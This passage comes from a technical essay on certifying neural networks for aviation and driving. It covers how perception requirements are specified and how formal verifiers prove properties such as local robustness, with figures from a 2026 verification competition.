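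Agreement with the table is also different from safety. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the first network Julian and colleagues trained had 18% fewer near-collisions than the table it imitated. They attribute this to the network's smoother transitions between the situations listed in the table. Their next version, a set of smaller networks, had 25% more near-collisions than an updated table. Engineers had updated the table because the old one often interrupted a turning alert with "clear of conflict" before the danger was over. A complete specification can still be a poor one, so engineers have to validate it as they do for ordinary software.

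Premise 3 is false for this function, and for any other where a network replaces a larger or slower calculation. Such a network saves memory or time but does not give the aircraft a new ability. Engineers most want deep networks for functions like detecting a runway or a pedestrian, which have no such table.

### Perception, where examples replace the specification

Pai defines a learned model f as correct if f(x) = g(x) for every input x, where g is the true function from inputs to right answers. In collision avoidance, engineers already have g stored on a disk. For a pedestrian detector, there is no formula for telling from the pixels whether an image contains a pedestrian, so people have to supply g by labelling images one at a time. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) lists "data as requirements" among the ways to specify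 learned parts of a vehicle, alongside plain language and formal logic.

On their own, labelled images are a very weak specification. A program could satisfy a specification of a million labelled images by storing them and answering "no pedestrian" to every other image. Mistakes in the labels also become part of the requirement. If the people labelling the images overlook pedestrians behind fences, a network that ignores such pedestrians counts as correct.

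The required behaviour is slightly easier to write down for runways than for pedestrians. If engineers know the position of the camera and the surveyed corners of the runway, they can calculate where the runway should appear in the image. This calculation doesn't specify the variety of images that the scene could produce, which is the gap that Vidot and colleagues described. For pedestrians, even the right answer can be unclear, for example when a person appears only as a reflection in a shop window.

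### Partial requirements on the network

Engineers can still state some properties that a good detector should have. The most studied is local robustness, which means that the output does not change, or changes little, for any input within a small distance of a given one. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, give several versions of it. A simple form, for one fixed image x and a limit β, is:

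f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ smaller than β

One requirement might be that, for a particular photograph of a pedestrian, changing each pixel by up to 2 of its 256 brightness levels never makes the detection disappear. This is precise enough to prove for some networks. But a network that misses a pedestrian in deep shadow, and still misses her after every such change, is also locally robust at that image. Also requiring the correct answer on the unaltered image fixes this for the images listed in the requirement, but the requirement still doesn't cover a different pedestrian on a different street, whose picture differs by far more than two brightness levels per pixel.

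Engineers also cannot require the same property at every possible image. A long series of tiny changes can turn any picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road. If no tiny change may alter the detector's yes-or-no answer, both pictures must get the same answer. Only a detector that gives the same answer for every image would meet the requirement.

Allowing larger changes creates another danger. Suppose a requirement is that the network's answer must stay the same when up to 50 pixels change, and a distant pedestrian covers 40. A network that meets this requirement for a picture of an empty road must still report an empty road when the pedestrian appears. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this conflict on image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes to images that led human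 labellers to assign a different class, while models with certified robustness provably kept their original answer.

Other requirements come from logic or physics. A monotonic requirement limits which way the output can move when one input increases or decreases. For instance, the braking command must not get weaker as an obstacle gets closer, if everything else is equal. Under a symmetry requirement, ACAS Xu should give mirror-image advisories for mirror-image encounters. Both requirements compare the network's outputs only with one another, so a network can satisfy either one while being consistently wrong, for example by never braking or by always turning towards the intruder.

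A third physical fact is that people do not vanish between video frames. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) turns this into a rule for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Any object classified as a pedestrian within a 30-metre cone ahead must remain detected, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of frames while it is in the cone. This would expose flickering detections. But the rule applies only to objects the network has classified as pedestrians, so it does not cover a person the network misses from the start.

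### Human eyesight as the standard

Small changes in brightness are a poor model of weather. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose a more realistic requirement, that a change to an image should not affect the network's decisions if it does not affect people's. They used eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness, and measured each on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, towards 1, for very severe loss.

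To find out how much people tolerate, they recruited about 2,000 participants online. Each participant saw an image for a fifth of a second and chose between "car" and "not car". The team then looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the original images. For frost, this was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a network must be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second requirement, consistency, is that the network should keep giving the same answers within a similar range, whether or not they are right. Engineers can check this without labels.

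None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The networks fell short of the required accuracy by at most about half a percentage point on the sharper of two image collections, and by as much as eight points on the other, which consists of very small images. The team points out that nobody had trained these networks on the full range of changes that people tolerate, so better training might close the gap.

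Both requirements compare the network with its own performance on clear images. In an example by Hu and colleagues, a network recognises one of three original images and two of six brightness-altered ones. Its accuracy is 33% on both sets, so it meets the accuracy requirement, but it fails the consistency requirement because one of its six answers changed. A network that made the same mistakes throughout would meet both requirements, so a detector that misses every child in clear weather and in frost could comply. The thresholds also apply only to the task and type of image in the experiment, so a runway detector would need new experiments, probably with pilots.

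### Requirements on the data

If the examples act as the specification, engineers can set requirements for them. They start from the operational design domain, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to define for the learned component itself, in more detail than for the whole system. EASA's guidance does not prescribe a procedure for this, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) offers one. Developers list the relevant parameters with their ranges and distributions, then check whether the dataset covers them. For a runway detector, they could require at least 1,000 images for every combination of distance, visibility and height of the sun.

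Such lists grow quickly. Ten parameters with five levels each have nearly ten million combinations, and many of these are rare or impossible. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that experts can often state the range of a single parameter, but find it almost impossible to say in advance how parameters depend on one another when weather is involved. They therefore derive the domain from recorded conditions. Each record i gives a new condition x a closeness score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as follows:

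α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two records give scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and all others are negligible, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. The condition belongs to the domain if the total reaches a set threshold. This is cautious, because conditions unlike any record fall outside the domain. But the method can use only parameters that somebody recorded. If nobody recorded whether the runway paint was worn, the method can't distinguish worn paint from fresh paint.

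Recent datasets show that this approach is useful but hard to get right. LARD is a public collection of runway images, mostly from Google Earth, built around a declared operational design domain. Bougacha et al. (2026) report in *LARD 2.0* that the first version's method of sampling camera positions led to unrealistic landings, which made it hard to judge how models would really perform. They narrowed the cone of approach positions, divided it into segments and added airports with several runways. For city driving, *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a process for deriving the domain from planned driving scenarios, finding conditions missing from existing datasets and planning new recordings to fill the gaps. Where a dataset lacks weather labels, the team considers taking them from a historical weather service, although the service's figures may not match the conditions the car encountered.

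The conditions in such a list may also not match what affects the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies vision-based landing, notes that system-level limits do not always match limits in the data. For example, the condition "visibility above five kilometres" can be met whether the lens is clean or smeared.

A dataset can meet all its requirements and still leave out something dangerous. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking. A detector may ignore a person on a skateboard because the person moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. This could happen even if the dataset covered every age, pose and type of weather, if nobody had thought of speed as a parameter. Pai would treat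 the failure as a fault in the description of the domain, much as engineers treat a lack of robustness in ordinary airborne software as a fault in its requirements. This tells engineers what to correct after a failure, but it does not help them find the missing parameter beforehand.

### Requirements on the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest avoiding the problem. They argue that a formal specification of the network may be unnecessary, because engineers can specify the whole system more easily. Their example is a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. The later paper by Seshia and colleagues writes this as a rule that must hold at all times:

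vehicle moving ⇒ distance to every object > Δ

The rule is not written in terms of pixels or pedestrians. Engineers can check it in a simulator, which stores the position of every object. *VERIFAI* (2019), a testing toolkit, runs the network in simulation together with the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings, and searches for violations of the rule for the whole system.

A car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane for no reason satisfies a rule that applies only while the car is moving. Engineers can add a rule against needless stops, but they then have to define "needless". Simulator results also depend on what the simulator includes. A network that fails to detect skateboarders can still pass if the simulator contains none.

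A rule for the system also has to become a requirement for the network, because the team building the network needs a target. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints they derive from system rules only show where to look for failures and do not specify the network. In simple cases, engineers can derive an exact requirement. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking program loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive missed detections, and a physics calculation shows that 5 more lead to a crash, so the network must never miss the vehicle 14 times in a row. This requirement is as precise as the one for a landing-gear warning, and the team did not have to define what a car looks like. They still need labelled recordings or a simulator to know when a vehicle was really there.

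Using all these substitutes together removes many bad networks, but not all. Suppose a detector misses everyone in a wheelchair, and neither the list of data requirements nor the simulator includes wheelchairs. The detector can still be locally robust, respect the physical constraints, perform as well in frost as in clear weather, and pass every simulated test. Engineers can add wheelchairs to the data and the simulator once somebody thinks of them, but they cannot do this for cases that nobody has thought of. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes this difference between intended and specified behaviour as a semantic gap.

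AI may help engineers write more complete requirements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unstated human expectations. It proposes that foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) draft candidate requirements from these sources, and that engineers then test the drafts with consistency checks, data and human review. A model that has processed thousands of accident reports might well suggest requirements that cover wheelchairs and skateboards. But this is a research agenda, and a longer list of requirements could still be incomplete.

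### Pilots have no full specification either

Authorities already rely on perception that nobody has fully specified. No document defines every way a runway may look to a pilot, and pilots qualify through training, examinations and check flights. A hand-written runway detector would have the same incomplete top-level requirement. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry note that good formal specifications are hard to write even in fields where formal verification has succeeded. Pai cites aviation's performance standards for particular kinds of equipment as a model for learned functions, although the existing standards do not address machine learning.

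This objection shows that premise 3 is not an absolute barrier. If an authority can accept a pilot without a complete definition of "runway", the lack of one cannot by itself rule out a network. But the comparison with pilots is weaker for predicting failures. An examiner has much the same eyesight as the candidate, and can reasonably assume that someone who finds the runway in haze will also find it in light rain. Hu and colleagues show that this kind of inference is unsafe for networks. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, failed to recognise cars in altered images that gave people no difficulty. The inference is also unsafe for a hand-written detector, but less so, because its designers can predict some failures from how it works. If it looks for two long bright edges, for example, they can predict that it will fail in snow.

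Every copy of a network has the same blind spot, whereas one pilot's blind spot affects only that pilot's flights, and a second pilot may notice the mistake. A pilot who sees something strange can also abandon the landing. An ordinary detector produces an output for any image, including random noise, so it needs a separate way to identify images it cannot handle reliably.

A network without a full specification therefore needs more evidence of performance than a pilot does, because each successful test is weaker evidence about untested cases. The partial requirements can supply some of the evidence, since each is precise enough to test and a few are precise enough to prove. For perception, though, the case for certification must rest mainly on how rarely the network fails in the conditions it will operate in, which makes premise 5 more important than premise 3.

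## How a property of a network is proved, and for what size of network

Whether premise 4 is true depends on what engineers want to prove. Nobody can prove that a pedestrian detector is correct in every respect, because there is no complete specification to prove it against. But engineers can try to prove any single requirement that is precise enough. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, as opposed to testing some of them. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the problem is to decide whether this statement is true:

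for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether a network maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y. For local robustness, X contains every image close to one photograph, and Y contains every output that ranks the right class first. For collision avoidance, X might contain every encounter with a nearby aircraft approaching from the left, and Y every output that advises a strong right turn. The verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or runs out of time without an answer.

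### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The requirement is that y never exceeds 0.25. Testing cannot settle this, because there are infinitely many pairs of inputs.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. The output y is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. It doesn't disprove the requirement either, because y can never reach 1. That would take both h₁ = 1, which requires x₁ = 1, and h₂ = 0, which requires x₁ = 0. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the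 two units as independent, although they share their inputs.

Splitting the problem solves this. The second unit's sum is never negative, so that unit always passes it through unchanged. Only the first unit is undecided, and there are two cases:

- If x₁ is at most x₂, the first unit outputs 0, and y = −(x₁ + x₂), which is never above 0.
- If x₁ is at least x₂, the first unit outputs x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which is never above 0 either.

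The output never exceeds 0, so the requirement holds for every possible input.

A proof with n undecided units may need up to 2ⁿ cases, so verification can become very slow. But the number of undecided units depends on X as well as on the network. If x₁ ranges only from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.4, the first unit's sum lies between 0.2 and 1. Neither unit is then undecided, and the proof needs only one case. A large network can therefore be easy to verify for a small set of inputs.

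### Exact solvers and fast bounds

Two kinds of general-purpose solver can handle the cases automatically. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) takes the network's equations together with the opposite of the requirement, here y > 0.25, and searches for values that satisfy them all. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that there is none, the requirement is proved. In mixed-integer programming, an optimiser searches for the largest possible y. Each undecided unit gets a switch d that can only be 0 or 1. If the unit's weighted sum z lies between l (below zero) and u (above zero), four inequalities describe its output h exactly:

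h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

Setting d to 0 forces h to be 0, and setting d to 1 forces h to equal z. Both kinds of solver are complete, meaning that they always reach the right answer given enough time and exact arithmetic, but they become slow when many units are undecided.

Linear bound propagation is much faster. Instead of following both cases of an undecided unit, it encloses the unit's output between two straight lines. The upper line is:

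h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Subtracting h₂ gives y ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂, which is at most 0.5. This is tighter than the interval bound of 1 because the formula includes the inputs that the units share, but it still doesn't prove that y stays below 0.25. Linear bounds are sound, since they never prove a false property, but incomplete, since they can fail to prove a true one.

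Branch and bound combines splitting with fast bounds. The verifier first computes linear bounds for all of X. If they are too loose, it splits the problem, either at an undecided unit or by cutting X in half, and computes new bounds for each part. It sets aside the parts it has proved and splits the others again. In the example, it fails at 0.5, splits at the first unit and succeeds. Once the verifier has split every undecided unit, each remaining case is linear and linear programming can decide it, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. Networks with smooth functions, such as transformers (the design behind language models), never become linear, so this guarantee does not extend to them.

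| Method | Upper limit on y in the example | Complete for ReLU networks? | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1 | No | Almost any size, but the limits soon become too loose |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | No | Millions of weights |
| SMT and mixed-integer solvers | 0 | Yes | Small networks |
| Branch and bound with linear bounds | 0, after one split | Yes, given enough time | Millions of weights, if X is small |

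### Reluplex and its ten properties

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was the first SMT solver designed for deep networks. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. During the search it lets some units break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 early networks for ACAS Xu, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation. Each network had 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its inputs were the other five values that define an encounter. The advisory with the lowest score is the one recommended.

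The ten properties are rules that a pilot would recognise. If the intruder is straight ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn. If the vertical separation is large, the network must never advise a strong turn. Each rule covers a region of encounters, whereas local robustness covers only inputs near one point.

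Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 contest, three verifiers answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The winner needed about two seconds for many of them.

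The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Each failure comes with a specific encounter in which the network breaks the rule. Engineers can inspect that encounter to decide whether the network or the rule is wrong. In a newer set of 50 tests of whether ACAS Xu networks respond monotonically to their inputs, the leading verifiers found a counterexample in every one.

Premise 4 no longer holds for networks of this kind. They have few inputs and a few hundred units, and verifiers can prove or disprove precise properties over large regions of their input space. The ten properties are only a partial specification, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in cases they don't cover.

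### What NP-completeness implies after October 2026

Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and checking a proposed one takes a single run of the network. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in NP.

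The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, a ReLU unit can compute max(0, B − A − C) for this clause, which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network's output adds up the failures, and further units reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Some input then gives zero failures exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was quick on every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

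NP-completeness therefore means that no verifier can handle all networks in polynomial time unless P equals NP, that is, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, which is still an open question. NP-completeness never established that verification takes exponential time, so researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for that claim. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Translating a 3-SAT formula into a network takes only a few units per variable and clause, so the same kind of limit would have applied to verifying networks.

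In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, roughly as n · log log n / √(log n). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The stronger version of the hypothesis, which concerned formulas with longer clauses, is also false. Nobody can now cite either hypothesis as a general reason why verifying a network must take exponential time.

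The refutation doesn't provide a practical verifier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. For the faster version, the formula must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Even a practical algorithm of this kind might not help with networks, because engineers would have to turn all of the network's arithmetic into logic. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and if each multiplication takes at least a thousand logic gates, the formula has more than 13 million variables. Trying every on-off pattern of the network's units has an exponent of 300, so an algorithm with an exponent somewhat smaller than 13 million could still be far slower.

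Both results also concern the worst case, so they are little guide to the networks engineers train. The 2026 contest included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Trying every combination of values for 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ steps, yet four verifiers solved all 100 problems, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. In practice, premise 4 has to rest on how well verifiers perform on real networks.

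### What verifiers could decide in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual contest for network verifiers, provides the best evidence. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses branch and bound on graphics processors, tuning the slopes of the bounding lines (the α) and including the conditions from each split in the bounds (the β).

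The same tool had won the year before, when it answered 2,575 questions across 16 benchmarks, 1,493 of them with proofs, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The benchmarks changed between the two contests, so the difference between the totals doesn't measure a year's progress.

The overall share for 2026 is also flattering, because almost a third of the questions came from one benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 weights each. The winner's results on individual benchmarks are more informative:

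| Benchmark | Weights per network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten advisory rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robustness, monotonicity, expected ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
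| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | Local robustness, from one changed pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size alone evidently does not determine how hard it is to verify. The verifier answered every question about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but left more than a third undecided for transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. The VGG16 result rests on only 18 questions, and some of them allow just one pixel to change, so the state of most units is known from the start. The transformers are harder because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and straight-line bounds on such products are loose. Their designers had already cut them down to two or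 three layers to make verification feasible, and the transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this result deserves little weight because the benchmark's creators had removed nearly all the images with counterexamples. A faulty tool that reported a proof for every question would also have scored 200. On other benchmarks, the organisers judged ten of ACT's answers wrong.

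The benchmark also excludes every CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image that basic linear bounds could already handle, so the share of decided questions is lower than it would be on an ordinary set of photographs. On the other hand, the CIFAR-100 networks were trained in a way designed to make them easier to verify, unlike most networks in use.

Some robustness questions stay undecided even for networks trained to make robustness easier to prove. Before the contest, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 such questions about six image networks trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It left 2,994 undecided, or about 5%. For one of the wider networks, the share was 14%.

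The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that does no splitting, give an idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples by following the slope of the network's output, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs against the winner's 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which explains part of that gap.

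Few of these networks are close to what an aircraft camera would need. One exception is a network from Collins Aerospace with 1.8 million weights and 1.2 million inputs, about enough for a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. The contest included six questions about this network, and four verifiers found counterexamples for all six. These results show that verifiers can find faults at this scale, but no contest result has yet shown that they can prove useful properties there.

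### An aviation regulator's trial

*IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, describes a study by EASA and Collins Aerospace of formal methods as part of learning assurance. They tried the methods on a deep network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance.

The partners used formal methods, supported by statistics, to check data quality, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. EASA concludes that formal methods can help meet several of its objectives for certifying machine learning, but reports that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks with more inputs. It passed the results to its research project MLEAP.

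Collins supplied the contest's benchmark on remaining life, which has three types of property. The networks estimate remaining life from 400 to 800 numbers, which are readings from several sensors at successive times. A robustness property requires the estimate to stay nearly the same when between 2 and 16 of these numbers change by 5% to 40%. A monotonicity property might require that stronger vibration not lengthen a bearing's expected life. The third type requires the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever certain inputs are within given ranges.

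Seven verifiers answered all 62 questions in 2026, which is good evidence that formal proof works for networks of this size in a real aviation function. But the robustness proofs allow at most 16 readings to change while hundreds of others stay fixed, so they would not cover a fault that disturbs every sensor at once. The function is also far less critical than landing or collision avoidance, because ground crews use its output and the aircraft doesn't act on it in flight.

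### How far a local proof reaches

A local proof covers only the inputs near one chosen point. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, a proof that allows every pixel to change by up to two brightness levels covers 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, or about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰. No test could cover that many, but they are a tiny fraction of the 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible images. Most of the rest are noise that no camera would record. Even so, the next photograph from a moving aircraft will almost certainly lie outside every region with a proof, because most of its pixels will have changed by more than two levels.

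The contest's MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera shifts slightly. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties and refuted 6. But a property may allow a shift of only a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. At that size, for one object under one lighting condition, it would take 50,000 proofs to cover one metre of movement along a straight line.

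Local proofs are still useful because they prove that slight sensor noise cannot change the network's answer at the chosen points, which no amount of testing can do. If a network passes at 95 of 100 randomly chosen photographs, engineers can also estimate how often it would pass at others. That estimate is statistical and depends on the photographs being representative, so premise 5 applies to it.

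When a network has only a few inputs, engineers can cover the whole input space with local proofs. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier project that divided a simplified version of the ACAS Xu domain into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verifier based on linear bounds checked whether every advisory the network could give agreed with the official table. Where the bounds were too loose, the project used exact solvers, including Reluplex. The two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. For boxes without a proof, the system used the table itself.

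Each proof covers every situation in a box, including those between the listed situations, which checking the list alone would miss. To keep the number of boxes manageable, the project fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters in which vertical separation had already been lost, which left three inputs. Each further input multiplies the number of boxes, and a network that takes camera images has thousands of inputs or more.

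### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verification methods assume exact real numbers, but the computer on an aircraft rounds. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Each unit in a network adds up many products, and different processors may add them in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

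In the 2025 contest, some counterexamples broke the property on one computer but not on another, so the organisers changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample now refutes a proof only if it breaks the property on a fixed reference system, with no numerical tolerance. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable, but not necessarily true on every machine.

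The simplest remedy for rounding errors is a safety margin. In the worked example, the true maximum is 0 and the limit is 0.25, so rounding errors of a millionth don't matter. Engineers can calculate the largest rounding error the aircraft's processor could introduce and prove a limit that is stricter by that amount. They can also use a verifier that accounts for rounding in its own calculations, as the French tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Deep networks with many additions need a larger margin, so a property that holds only narrowly may no longer be provable.

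Verifiers can also contain programming errors. In the 2026 contest, the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Capable verifiers have evidently become much easier to build, but a contest record is weak grounds for trusting one with an aircraft's safety.

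A verifier's result is easier to trust when another program can check the proof. Users can easily confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists usually comes without evidence, so they have to trust the entire verifier. Some researchers have built tools that record each step of the proof so that a much simpler program can check it. The contest's organisers hope to require such records eventually.

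### Proving a property of the whole system

A single output is rarely a hazard in itself. In collision avoidance, whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how both aircraft respond. Engineers can check for collisions over a whole encounter with closed-loop reachability. They start with the set of all states in which an encounter could begin. A verifier determines every output the network could give for states in that set, and a model of the aircraft's motion gives the set of all states that could follow a moment later. The engineers then repeat the process from the new set. If none of the sets contains a collision, no encounter that begins in the starting set can end in one within the time covered.

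The sets are approximations, and careless ones grow quickly. Suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft that is p metres to the right of the centreline. A verifier has proved that, for any p between −2 and 2, the network changes p by −0.5p in each second, to within 0.1 metres. The aircraft starts between 1 and 2 metres to the right. If the calculation treats position and correction as independent intervals, the correction lies between −1.1 and −0.4, and the possible positions spread as follows:

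- after one second, from −0.1 to 1.6 metres
- after two seconds, from −1.0 to 1.75 metres
- after three seconds, from about −2.0 to 2.35 metres

The last range extends beyond 2 metres, where the proof about the network no longer applies. Yet the aircraft is converging on the centreline, because a larger error always leads to a larger correction. A calculation that accounts for this link puts the new position within 0.1 metres of 0.5p. The range is then 0.4 to 1.1 metres after one second and 0.1 to 0.65 metres after two.

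This form also allows a proof that holds for all time. If the aircraft starts anywhere between −2 and 2 metres, its next position lies between −1.1 and 1.1 metres, so it can never leave the original range. Engineers call such a range forward invariant. One benchmark in the 2026 contest requires proofs of this kind over the entire state space of several control tasks with two to six variables. The winner proved 6 of the benchmark's 12 properties and refuted the other 6. On another benchmark, on the stability of a small drone controlled by a network, it proved 68 of 80 properties and refuted the other 12.

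Christensen and colleagues report that earlier researchers used reachability analysis to prove that HCAS and VCAS avoid collisions. They also cite a comparison of several verification methods for this task, which found that no tool was both complete and able to scale. With each tool, covering a larger share of encounters took longer.

Cameras make closed-loop proofs harder, because engineers would need a formula that turns the aircraft's position into an image. One proposed solution is to train a second network, called a generator, to produce the images. In a contest benchmark on taxiing, the generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that stand for variations in the scene. The controller steers by the generated image, so the combined network has four inputs instead of one for each pixel. Nine verifiers decided all 60 questions about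 this network. In 59 cases they proved that the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula. The taxiing calculation above starts from this kind of result.

The proof then covers only the images that the generator can produce. The model of motion limits the proof in a similar way. In the drone benchmark, this model is a small network trained to imitate the drone's physics. A collision-avoidance proof assumes limits on how late a pilot reacts and how sharply the other aircraft turns. The verifier cannot prove these assumptions, though engineers can test them against flight data.

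## What accuracy is lost when a network is built to be provable

Engineers can also make proofs easier by changing the network instead of the verifier. They can train the network on the bounds that a verifier computes, limit how fast its output can change as the input changes, or take a vote among its predictions on many noisy copies of each input. Each method usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, so how well it works as a response to premise 4 depends on how much accuracy is lost.

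Ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy measure the loss. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share on which the network is both correct and proved locally robust, so it depends on how large a change to the image the proof covers.

Researchers measure that size in two main ways. An image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance.

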